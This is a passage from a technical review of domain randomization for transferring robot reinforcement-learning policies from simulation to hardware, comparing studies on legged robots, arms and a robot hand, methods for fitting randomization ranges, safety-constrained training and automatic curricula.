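Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) supplied the missing comparison, a recurrent policy trained without randomization, in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*. They used Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. They trained recurrent and memoryless networks with and without dynamics randomization, training each of the four combinations ten times. They then timed how long each policy kept the real robot walking, up to 40 seconds.

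- **Recurrent with randomization.** All ten policies walked for the full 40 seconds.
- **Recurrent without randomization.** Two of the ten lasted 40 seconds, and the average was 11.7 seconds.
- **Memoryless without randomization.** One of the ten lasted 40 seconds, and the average was 12.3 seconds.
- **Memoryless with randomization.** These policies shook so badly that Siekmann and colleagues did not test them on the robot, for fear of damaging it.

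This is stronger evidence than the puck experiment, because ten separate training runs show that the result does not depend on one network that happened to train well. It also shows that randomization can fail to help a policy without memory. Siekmann and colleagues think their wide randomization prevented the memoryless networks from learning properly.

Without randomization, the recurrent networks earned much higher rewards in simulation than the memoryless ones but walked no better on the robot. Siekmann and colleagues conclude that these networks had overfitted to the simulator's physics. They also believe that Cassie's real centre of mass is some distance from the simulated one, so they varied the simulated position of the pelvis's centre of mass especially widely. None of the policies trained without randomization could step in place, which requires more delicate balance than walking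 forward.

### Transfer without dynamics randomization

Other researchers got good results by improving the simulator or the controller. Kaspar, Munoz Osorio and Bock (2020), in *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization*, trained an industrial arm to insert a peg into a hole. Their first policies worked poorly on the real arm. They then ran scripted movements on it and used an optimization program to adjust the simulator's gravity, link masses and joint damping until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path.

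After this system identification, a policy trained without dynamics randomization inserted the peg in all 60 attempts, 20 at each of three hole positions. A policy trained with random gravity, masses, damping and friction did the same. The two differed only when Kaspar and colleagues switched to a triangular peg, which they had not used in training. The unrandomized policy again succeeded in all 60 attempts, and the randomized one in 50. All ten failures happened at the same hole position, so they may have had a single cause and should count for less than ten independent failures. Even without dynamics randomization, Kaspar and colleagues varied where the arm started and where the hole was during training.

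In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies in simulation that made a real four-legged robot, the Laikago, trot and pace with no dynamics randomization and no further training. Earlier researchers had found that policies for this robot did not transfer directly from simulation. To protect the hardware, Xie and colleagues tested the robustness of only one policy per gait, and they counted a test as passed if the robot kept its balance for more than ten seconds. The trotting robot carried up to 10 kg of added weight, about as much as in simulation. The pacing robot carried up to 8 kg, compared with 20 kg in simulation, so the simulation still differed from reality, but the policies were robust enough to work despite the difference.

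Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to two design choices. The first is softer joints. Their policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring. They set the stiffness to 40, whereas the earlier team had used 220. When a foot hits the ground sooner than expected, a soft joint gives way instead of forcing the leg along its planned path. The second choice is giving the policy an estimate of the body's velocity, which helps it stop sideways drift.

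Xie and colleagues then reversed each choice. Policies with a stiffness of 160 failed on the real robot, and so did policies without the velocity estimate. Adding dynamics randomization did not make either kind work, and training with sideways pushes did not make up for the missing velocity estimate. They write that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient in this setting.

Randomization also reduced the trotting policy's speed with their preferred design, from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. How much speed a robot loses may depend on the form of the policy. In the simulated tests of *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot received a command to run at 4 metres per second. Randomized training reduced the median speed of a policy built around rhythmic leg movements from 3.87 to 2.86 metres per second,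 but that of an ordinary network only from 3.86 to 3.78. It also eliminated falls, which had numbered two in eight runs for the rhythmic policy and one in eight for the ordinary network.

Xie and colleagues did find that randomizing one important parameter, the control delay, helped. Their policies trained without randomization failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds coped with 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. The Laikago's delay is usually below 4 milliseconds, so it did not need this protection, but a robot with slower electronics might.

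A third experiment shows how easily the conclusion can change. In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) trained policies to move a robot arm to a target and hold it there. They trained five networks for each method and ran the best one on the real arm with the same 50 targets. The score is a penalty for distance from the target, so closer to zero is better.

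| Joint speed limit in training | No randomization | Full randomization |
|---|---|---|
| About 57° per second | −142.5 | −109.1 |
| 20° per second, as on the real arm | −129.1 | −197.2 |

In the first setting, the fully randomized policy was the best learned policy. In the second, it did much worse than the policy trained without randomization, although the arm, the targets and the randomization ranges were the same. Josifovski and colleagues explain that a slower robot explores less of its surroundings in a given time, which makes learning under strong randomization much harder. In both settings, the randomized policy scored about the same on the real arm as in simulation, so the reality gap was small even when the policy was poor. A standard program that calculates joint movements from the arm's geometry scored −77.5, better than every learned policy. Josifovski and colleagues add that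 they would need more experiments on the robot to tell whether the differences are statistically significant.

### Hardware comparisons from 2026

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a result about as clear as OpenAI's with cube images. In one simulated setting, a policy trained without randomization or noise survived 95% of runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two randomized policies. But on the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomization or noise caused strong vibrations and instant falls. The ablation removed both together, so it cannot separate their effects.

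Results were more mixed for a walking robot in a test hall built to resemble the Moon's surface. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares policies trained with no randomization, with random friction and with random slopes. The researchers ran ten trials in randomly alternating order so that a draining battery or worn parts would not count against any one policy. In one test, all three policies did well. Elsewhere, the friction policy fell in some trials and succeeded in others, and the researchers conclude that random slopes helped the robot cross uneven ground. The benefit thus depended on whether training had varied the condition that made the test hard.

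*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies on a real humanoid with modified feet and extra batteries, walking on soft ground. Each training method was run with several random seeds. Every policy trained with ordinary parameter randomization collapsed, while every policy trained with artificial disturbances to the joint torques kept a steady pace. These disturbances are also a form of randomization, so the experiment compares two kinds of randomization and does not measure the benefit of randomization over none.

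*DexSim2Real* (2026) covers six tasks for dexterous robots. With ordinary randomization, success rates in simulation and reality differed by 28.5 percentage points on average. The difference was 19.2 points when an automatic method set the ranges, and 8.3 points in a system where a model trained on images and text guides the randomization. Replacing only this guidance with ordinary randomization in that system lowered real-world success by 12.4 points.

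Some of the evidence comes from fixes made after a robot failed. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid held its ankles too stiffly and often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The stiffness had caused no trouble in simulation, so the team added random bumps to the simulated ground.

Robot arms that learn from demonstrations also benefit from variety. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best model put a real banana on a plate in five of ten attempts after training with varied backgrounds, lighting and object positions, but in only one of ten when the object positions did not vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that models trained on unvaried data did badly on a real robot, and that varying the camera position and table height helped most. It also reports better results from randomizing the background or camera position for every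 image instead of once per episode. Unlike a new object size, a new background cannot disrupt the simulated physics mid-episode.

### What distinguishes the cases

The studies differ most obviously in how accurate their simulators were. Kaspar and colleagues could do without dynamics randomization only after system identification. Xie and colleagues had a very short delay and a manufacturer's figure for the robot's body mass that is typically within 5% of the true value. Unrandomized policies mostly failed for Peng and colleagues, who had a poorly calibrated arm, and for Siekmann and colleagues, whose robot had a misplaced centre of mass.

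Randomization can also need to be combined with better modelling. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes simulated training for a four-legged Unitree Go1 that randomized friction, mass, terrain and pushes. Transfer to the real robot remained a significant problem until the researchers added a neural network that imitates how its motors respond. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead uses a controller that makes the real motors respond like the simulated ones. Its developers report zero-shot transfer on an arm, a wheeled robot with legs and a humanoid.

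A second difference is how well the hardware and its controller tolerate errors. Xie and colleagues used soft joints, and Kaspar and colleagues used a controller that yields on contact and limits the arm's position and speed. A four-legged robot is also easier to keep upright than a two-legged one. Xie and colleagues expect the reality gap to be larger for running and jumping than for the gaits they tested.

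Memory may also matter, because a network that can track the simulator's behaviour over time has more opportunity to overfit to it. The successful unrandomized policies on the Laikago and the peg-in-hole arm used only the current state. When Kaspar and colleagues added the last four observations and actions, the policy failed in 3 of 60 attempts with the triangular peg, compared with none without them. The difference is small but consistent with the result on Cassie.

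The two successes without dynamics randomization provide little evidence about vision. Kaspar and colleagues located the hole with a printed marker that a camera can recognize easily, and the Laikago policies used no camera. Both results are therefore compatible with the large effects of visual randomization in OpenAI's experiment.

Most of these explanations rest on comparisons between teams that used different robots, tasks and learning algorithms. Xie and colleagues tested their explanation directly by changing joint stiffness and velocity feedback on one robot. None of these studies varied simulator accuracy, memory and randomization in the same experiment.

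### Few trials and no common test

Researchers commonly run ten trials per policy, which leaves wide uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in five of the ten, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Researchers would need about 60 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 70% and a 90% success rate. Ten trials are enough to detect only very large effects, such as a robot that falls immediately.

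Results can vary widely even for one policy on one task. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports ten trials in which a robot hand repeatedly turned a cube to new orientations until it failed. The counts of successful turns were 3, 27, 8, 2, 15, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 5. The mean is 7.1, or 4.9 without the best trial. With this much variation, another method that averaged 10 over ten trials would not clearly be better.

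Measuring how much a result depends on the training run requires testing several separately trained networks, not running more trials of one. Siekmann and colleagues tested ten networks of each kind on the robot. OpenAI reported the best of several networks, as did Josifovski and colleagues, which shows what a method can achieve but not what a designer should expect from one attempt.

Hardware also changes between experiments. An older OpenAI policy for turning a block in a robot hand had averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but it averaged only 4.0 when OpenAI ran it again after changes to its equipment. Comparisons with results from another laboratory, on another robot, are even less reliable.

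A shared real-world test would help, but Josifovski and colleagues describe most published successes as single implementations on highly customized systems. They chose a simple task and released their simulator and code so that others could repeat it. For humanoids, the newer *LocoManiLab* (2026) pairs three tasks on a real Unitree G1 with simulated versions. But the scenes differ somewhat between simulator and laboratory, and a person judges success on the real robot, so *LocoManiLab* cautions against comparing the absolute success rates directly.

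## What must the designer know in advance, and what happens when the ranges are wrong?

In domain randomization, the designer must encode what they know about the real environment in the distribution $p(c)$ before training starts. They choose which parameters vary, over what ranges, how likely each value and combination of values is, and how often the simulator redraws them. Peng and colleagues published their choices for the robot arm that pushes a puck.

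| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each link of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Gains of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Rate $\lambda$ of the random delay between actions | 125 to 1,000 per second |

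Damping is resistance that grows with speed. The controller's gains set how hard it pulls each joint towards the policy's target angle. Each link has its own mass and each joint has its own damping, so the full list, including sensor noise, has 95 parameters.

The widths of the ranges seem to reflect how easily a person can measure each quantity. Anyone can measure a table to within a few centimetres, but the damping inside a joint is hard to observe, and its range spans a factor of 100. Peng and colleagues drew masses, damping, friction and gains on a logarithmic scale, so a link's mass is as likely to fall between half the default and the default as between the default and twice the default. Uniform draws from 0.25 to 4 times the default mass would have made four links in five heavier than the default. The real puck weighs about 0.2 kg, which is the middle of its range on the logarithmic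 scale.

Most of these values stay fixed for an episode, but the sensor noise and the interval between actions change at every step. The interval is 40 milliseconds plus a random delay whose mean, $1/\lambda$, is between 1 and 8 milliseconds. The simulator draws $\lambda$ once per episode, so the timing is steady in some episodes and erratic in others.

### Which parameters mattered

Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one source of variation missing and ran them on the real arm.

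| Missing from training | Success on the robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 28 |
| Random interval between actions | 0.29 | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 0.25 | 12 |
| Random link masses | 0.64 | 22 |
| Random puck friction | 0.48 | 27 |

The largest losses in the puck-pushing task came from leaving out variation in timing and sensing. A designer would probably think of friction and mass first, and one who randomized only the physics of the arm and the puck would have missed timing and sensing. The result for link mass is the least certain. If varying it made no difference, the full policy would still lead by this much by chance in about one comparison in thirty.

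These figures also depend on the values at which Peng and colleagues fixed each parameter. If the fixed friction had matched the real table, leaving out the variation in friction would probably have hurt performance less. A designer also can't assume that the ranking holds for another task. Random image noise, for example, hardly mattered for the object detectors of Tobin and colleagues.

### Too narrow and too wide

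The example of the robot crossing a floor shows what happens when the designer randomizes the right parameter over the wrong range. The fast policy earns 10 if the friction is within 0.05 of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The steady policy earns 7 if the friction is between 0.3 and 0.8 and, we now assume, 0 otherwise. A third policy, "crawl", earns 3 at any friction. The real floor has a friction of 0.62.

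| Training range | Fast | Steady | Crawl | Training selects | Return on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Fast | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | Steady | 7 |
| 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.53 | 1.84 | 3 | Crawl | 3 |

The widest range includes the real floor, and the selected policy works there, but its return is 4 lower than the steady policy's would have been. The narrow range is worse, and the designer can't see the problem in training, because this range produces the highest return there and the lowest on the real floor. With an overly wide range, the designer can at least see in simulation that the robot only ever crawls.

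A small change in the range can produce a different policy. With a lower limit of 0.1, the steady policy does better if the upper limit is below about 1.27. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.3 would therefore produce a robot that crawls instead of one that walks, even though the designer has no evidence about floors with that much grip.

The shape of the distribution can matter as much as its limits. When values are drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.2, the steady policy averages 3.18 and beats crawl. Log-uniform draws from the same range fall below 0.3 in 44% of episodes, compared with 18% for uniform draws. This lowers the steady policy's average to 2.76, which is worse than crawl's.

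Correlations between parameters are easier to overlook, because a list of ranges does not show them. Suppose an arm has seven links and the designer draws each mass separately from Peng's range. A single link is more than twice its default mass in a quarter of episodes, but all seven are in only about one in 16,000. If the designer's figure for the metal's density is wrong, every mass is wrong in the same direction, and the policy has trained on very few such cases. Multiplying all the masses by one shared random factor would cover this case.

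Drawing each parameter separately can also produce impossible tasks. In *Closing the Sim-to-RealLoop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. When they randomized the peg, the rope and the box with the hole over wide ranges, a large share of the tasks were impossible because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short. If an impossible episode earns the same return whatever the policy does, it doesn't change which policy is best, but it uses simulation time and teaches the policy nothing.

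### Fitting the distribution to a real robot

Data from the real machine can replace some of these guesses. The method of Chebotar and colleagues, SimOpt, alternates between simulation and the robot:

1. Train a policy in simulation on the current distribution, which at first is the designer's guess.
2. Run the policy on the real robot a few times and record the observations.
3. Run the same policy in many simulators drawn from the distribution, and measure how far each simulated recording is from the real one.
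4. Shift the distribution towards the parameter values with the smallest distances, and repeat.

The distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with settings $\phi$ for its mean and covariance. At round $i$, with policy $\pi_i$, SimOpt looks for the settings that solve

$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[ D(\tau_c, \tau_{\text{real}}) \right]\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\left(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\Vert\, p_{\phi_i}\right) \leq \epsilon$$

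Here $\tau_c$ and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real recordings, and $D$ is the distance between them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The limit $\epsilon$ is needed because the policy $\pi_i$ learned only on the old distribution. In very different simulators, the policy might fail for reasons unrelated to the real robot, and its simulated recordings would be a poor basis for comparison with the real ones.

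The recordings do not have to contain the full state. For the swinging peg, Chebotar and colleagues used the arm's joint angles and the peg's position, so nobody had to measure the rope's thickness or stiffness. They also computed rewards only in simulation. They report that policies for the peg and for opening a cabinet drawer transferred to two different robot arms after very few real trials. In simulated tests, training on a very wide distribution was harder and more likely to fail than starting with a conservative one and letting SimOpt adjust it.

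SimOpt tends to narrow the distribution each round, because its objective is an average distance, which is smallest when all the probability is on the best-fitting value. Only the limit on each update and the decision to stop preserve some randomization, and the remaining width does not measure how uncertain the parameters are.

BayRn, the method in *Bayesian Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020), trains a policy on a candidate distribution and measures the policy's return on the real robot. It then chooses the next candidate using Bayesian optimization, a search method suited to problems that allow few trials. BayRn can therefore select a distribution with the wrong friction if the resulting policy works. Each candidate requires a complete training run.

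### Fitting the distribution to old recordings

Both methods have to run policies of unknown quality on hardware, which Fickinger and colleagues warn may be unsafe. Offline domain randomization avoids these runs by using existing recordings, perhaps from a human operator or an older controller. One such method, DROID, adjusts the simulator until it reproduces a single human demonstration. BayesSim trains a model to predict a distribution over the simulator's parameters from recordings. DROPO fits the mean and covariance of a Gaussian over those parameters. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

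Fickinger and colleagues analyse the kind of fit that DROPO makes. The data are $N$ transitions, each consisting of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s_i'$. The method chooses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that make these transitions most probable:

$$\max_{\mu,\, \Sigma} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)}\left[\, p^c(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i) \,\right]$$

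In an invented example, a simulated puck slides $c$ centimetres after a standard push, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The fit depends on what the real puck does.

- **The simulator is right.** The real slides average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The best fit has a mean of 10 and no spread, because the simulator's own error already explains the scatter.
- **The table is uneven.** The real slides average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Their variance is 4, of which the simulator explains 1, so the fitted distribution needs a variance of 3, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 cm.
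- **Backlash shortens every push.** The real slides average 8 cm instead of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The fitted mean moves to 8, and the spread is again zero.

In the second case, the randomization widens to cover an effect missing from the simulator. The third case is more dangerous, because fitting changes $c$ to account for the missing effect and leaves no spread to reveal the mistake. Suppose a push twice as hard doubles the slide, but backlash still takes off 2 cm. The fitted simulator predicts 16 cm, but the real puck slides 18 cm.

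### What the guarantees require

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the recordings accumulate, the fitted mean converges to the real parameter values and the covariance to zero. In their first theorem, the probability of an error larger than any chosen size goes to zero. In their second, which adds a smoothness condition, the estimate converges with probability one. Neither theorem gives the number of transitions needed.

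The recordings must contain enough information to identify the parameters. If the arm never touches the puck, no amount of recording can determine the puck's friction. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate then approaches a set of distributions that fit the recorded situations equally well. The data can't determine which of these is right for situations the robot hasn't yet met.

Other conditions are less troublesome in practice. The theorems assume independent transitions, but the first still holds if a fixed controller collected the data and its statistics do not drift. The basic proof also requires every recorded transition to have a minimum probability density under every candidate distribution. Ordinary Gaussian noise violates this, since its density falls towards zero far from the mean, but a weaker condition on rare transitions is enough for the first theorem. The smoothness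 condition applies to the parameters, so the robot's motion can still change abruptly, as when a foot hits the ground. A small change in friction typically alters the probability of each outcome only slightly.

The hardest condition to meet is that the real environment must belong to the simulator's family. Without it, the method settles on the distribution that fits the recordings best, as with the puck and the backlash. Fickinger and colleagues bound the loss in that case. If $\pi$ is the trained policy, $P^*$ describes the real transitions and $q$ the fitted ones averaged over $c$, then

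$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\leq\; \text{Gap}_{q}(\pi) + 4H^2 \, \Delta(P^*, q)$$

The first term on the right is the policy's shortfall in the fitted model, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\Delta$ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities over all states and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an episode of 100 steps, the second term stays below the largest possible gap, 100, only if $\Delta$ is less than 0.0025. $\Delta$ also does not measure how far a predicted state is from the true one. If the robot and the fitted model are both deterministic, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre in the predicted next position makes $\Delta$ equal to 1.

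When the conditions do hold, domain randomization with unlimited data becomes system identification, because the fitted ranges narrow until the policy trains in a single simulator. That is ideal if the simulator is right. A designer who relies on variation to make up for missing physics might instead set a minimum width for the fitted ranges.

### Which method fails where

Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022) compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*. They found that the methods that keep collecting new data depend on the quality of the current policy. For instance, if a policy drops the peg immediately, its recordings contain little about how the rope swings, and the next round starts from poor data.

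The offline methods sometimes failed because they replay recorded commands in the simulator without adjusting them to what the simulated robot does. A small early error puts the simulated robot in a different state from the real one, and the same commands can then have quite different effects. For example, a simulated hand that is slightly out of position may close on air where the real one held an object. Comparing single transitions, each starting from a recorded real state, keeps such errors from building up.

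Designers have also used language models to propose the ranges. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) first tested how far they could change each physical parameter before an initial policy stopped working in simulation. They gave these limits to a language model, which proposed narrower ranges for training. In the later *DexSim2Real*, a model plays a similar role in guiding the randomization. A language model may supply typical friction coefficients for rubber on tile, but it has no measurements of the robot in question, so its ranges are informed guesses. They also cover only parameters built into the simulator, as do the ranges from methods that widen them automatically as the policy improves in simulation.

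### What no range covers

Even a very accurate set of simulators may not be enough if the robot must stay within a strict limit. Some tasks have a cost as well as a reward, for example one unit for each step in which a robot touches an obstacle. The policy must keep its expected discounted cost within a budget the designer sets. The natural way to extend domain randomization to these tasks is to maximize the average reward over the simulators while keeping the average cost within the budget.

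*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent chooses once between actions A and B, then stays forever in one of two states. The first state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the second gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost of reaching the first state is $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. Suppose the budget is 4.59 and the probabilities are as follows.

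| Action | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Expected cost in simulation | Chance in reality | Expected cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 4.59 | 0.52 | 4.68 |
| B | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.51 | 4.59 |

Action A earns more reward than action B and just meets the budget in simulation, so training selects it. In reality A exceeds the budget, and only B is safe. The simulators are off by only one percentage point, and the same example works with any smaller error. Reweighting the simulators in $p(c)$ cannot help, because they all contain the same error.

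The overrun here is only 0.09, and it shrinks along with the error. The example also depends on a budget with no slack, since a designer who trained with a budget of 4.50 would have got action B. What it rules out is the idea that close simulators are safe without any margin. How large the margin must be follows from a bound in the same paper:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[C_c(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[ W_c(s,a) \right]$$

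The left side is the policy's expected cost in reality, and the first term on the right is its average cost in simulation. $W_c(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. Unlike $\Delta$, it depends on how far apart the predictions are, so a tiny error in position gives a tiny distance. The bound averages this distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change between nearby states.

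### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

Nobody can calculate $W_c$ without knowing the real environment. SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") replaces it with a measure of how much simulators' predictions differ. At each training step, $n$ randomly drawn simulators predict the next state from the current state and action. SPiDR computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds the variances to get $v(s,a)$. It then raises the cost of that step by $\lambda v(s,a)$, where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to Peng's delay rate). The policy learns to avoid situations in which small changes to the physics make a large difference. For a cart that balances a pole, the predictions differed most near the upright position, where a slight push decides which way the pole falls.

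The safety theorem in the paper by As and colleagues holds if the penalty is at least as large as the worst simulator's true error and some policy can satisfy the penalized budget. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, this error is at most a constant times $v$, plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows, plus a term for the mismatch between reality and the whole set of simulators. Adding simulators does not shrink this last term, so an error they all share can go unmeasured.

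Their own counterexample shows that the designer can't determine the right weight from the variance alone. All its simulators use the same probabilities, so their outputs differ only by chance, and the variance is nearly the same for both actions, 0.2499 for A and 0.25 for B. A weight of 0.36 adds about 0.09 to the cost of each action, which rules out A and puts B exactly at the budget limit. A smaller weight would let the agent choose A some of the time, and a larger one would rule out both actions.

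With the penalty, SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on two real robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. One was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The other was a four-legged Unitree Go1 that followed walking commands and incurred a cost whenever a joint came near the end of its range, where its legs might collide. The car also did better at its task with SPiDR, because the ordinary policy drove so fast that it often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality.

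Another experiment tested whether a wider range would be enough. The car trained in a simple simulator, and a second simulator with tyre forces and a detailed motor model stood in for reality. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe. The training simulator had no tyre forces, and changing the throttle parameter could not add them. SPiDR met the budget in this test, which suggests that disagreement over known parameters can sometimes point to situations where unknown physics also matters.

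Setting a stricter budget, which seems simpler, also fell short on the real car. Training with a budget of zero reduced the cost but never produced a policy that met the budget. A lower budget amounts to the same penalty everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators' predictions differ most.

SPiDR still needs prior knowledge, which the designer uses to choose the weight $\lambda$. The recommended procedure is to estimate the typical size of $v$ in simulation and choose weights that make the penalty about as large as the cost. The designer then starts on the real robot with the largest weight and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. For the car, a weight of 45 kept the cost within the budget and still produced a policy that reached the goal. The first run is safe only if the starting weight is large enough, and As and colleagues rely on the designer's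 knowledge of the simulator's accuracy to ensure this.

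## How does a curriculum widen the randomization as the agent improves?

The methods in the previous section set the training distribution from a designer's knowledge or from recordings of a real machine. A curriculum instead adjusts the distribution during training, using the policy's results in simulation.

### Why wide ranges can stall learning

Wide randomization early in training makes it more likely that every episode ends in the same early failure. The returns are then about equal, and the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a beginner's policy can succeed only if every parameter falls in the middle fifth of its range. With one randomized parameter, that happens in a fifth of episodes. With five, it happens in about one in 3,000, and with ten, in about one in ten million.

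Tiboni and colleagues trained ten policies to push a box with a robot arm, using fixed wide ranges for 17 parameters, and none learned any meaningful behaviour. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that strong randomization makes training unstable. Variation can also undo earlier learning. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated puck-pushing policy that lost good behaviour it had learned early on, because training kept mixing easy and hard environments at random.

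### Moving one boundary at a time

OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Each parameter has a lower and an upper boundary, and the simulator draws its value uniformly between them. For policy training, both boundaries start at a value calibrated on the real hand, so at first there is only one environment. The program then repeats these steps:

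1. Pick one parameter at random, and one of its two boundaries.
2. Set the parameter exactly to that boundary, draw all the others from their current ranges, and run the policy.
3. Add the number of successes in the episode to a list kept for that boundary.
4. Once the list holds a set number of results, average them and empty the list.
5. Move the boundary outward by a fixed step if the average reaches an upper threshold, or inward by the same step if it is at or below a lower threshold. Otherwise leave it in place.

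Between these tests, the program runs ordinary training episodes, sampling every parameter from its range. The policy also learns from the test episodes, which took up half the training time in OpenAI's implementation, according to Tiboni and colleagues.

In an invented example, a robot hand turns a block whose width ranges from 5.0 to 5.8 cm. After five episodes at either boundary, the curriculum moves that boundary outward by 0.2 cm if the average is above 20 successes and inward by 0.2 cm if it is below 10. Five episodes with a 5.8 cm block give 24, 31, 12, 22 and 26 successes, an average of 23, so the upper boundary moves to 6.0 cm. Five episodes with a 5.0 cm block average 14, so the lower boundary stays where it is. An average of 7 would have moved it to 5.2 cm.

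OpenAI measures the total amount of randomization by its entropy. For $d$ parameters with boundaries $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

This is the average logarithm of the widths, measured in nats per dimension. Suppose the example has one other parameter, a friction multiplier with a range of width 0.5. The entropy is then $(\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.5)/2 = -0.458$ before the upper boundary moves and $(\ln 1.0 + \ln 0.5)/2 = -0.347$ afterwards. A rise of 0.1 means the ranges are about 10% wider on average. The value depends on the units, since measuring the block in millimetres would add 1.15 to both figures. Only differences between runs with the same parameters and units are informative.

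Each test sets one parameter to an extreme while the others take random values. The widened ranges can therefore contain rare combinations, such as a large block with slippery fingers and a slow motor, in which the policy still fails.

### The block and the Rubik's cube

OpenAI tested the method on a five-fingered hand that turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

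| Training ranges | Training time | Entropy | Mean successes, simulated | Mean successes, real | Median, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | longer, at larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
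| Automatic, XXL | longer, at larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

The two policies trained for 13.8 days are the fairest comparison because they had the same network and learning settings. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, where the tests used the manual ranges, which the automatic policy had never trained on. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 successes (standard error 1.1) and the automatic policy averaged 13.3 (standard error 3.6). Luck in the ten trials is unlikely to explain this difference, although each figure comes from a single training run.

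OpenAI attributes the manual policy's failure to hardware changes that nobody had retuned the ranges for. The experiment therefore compares automatic ranges with outdated manual ones. Before the hardware changed, OpenAI's older hand-tuned policy had averaged 18.8 successes, and only the longest-trained automatic policy beat that figure.

Among the policies trained with automatic randomization, those with wider ranges transferred better. But the small, medium and large versions are snapshots of one training run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

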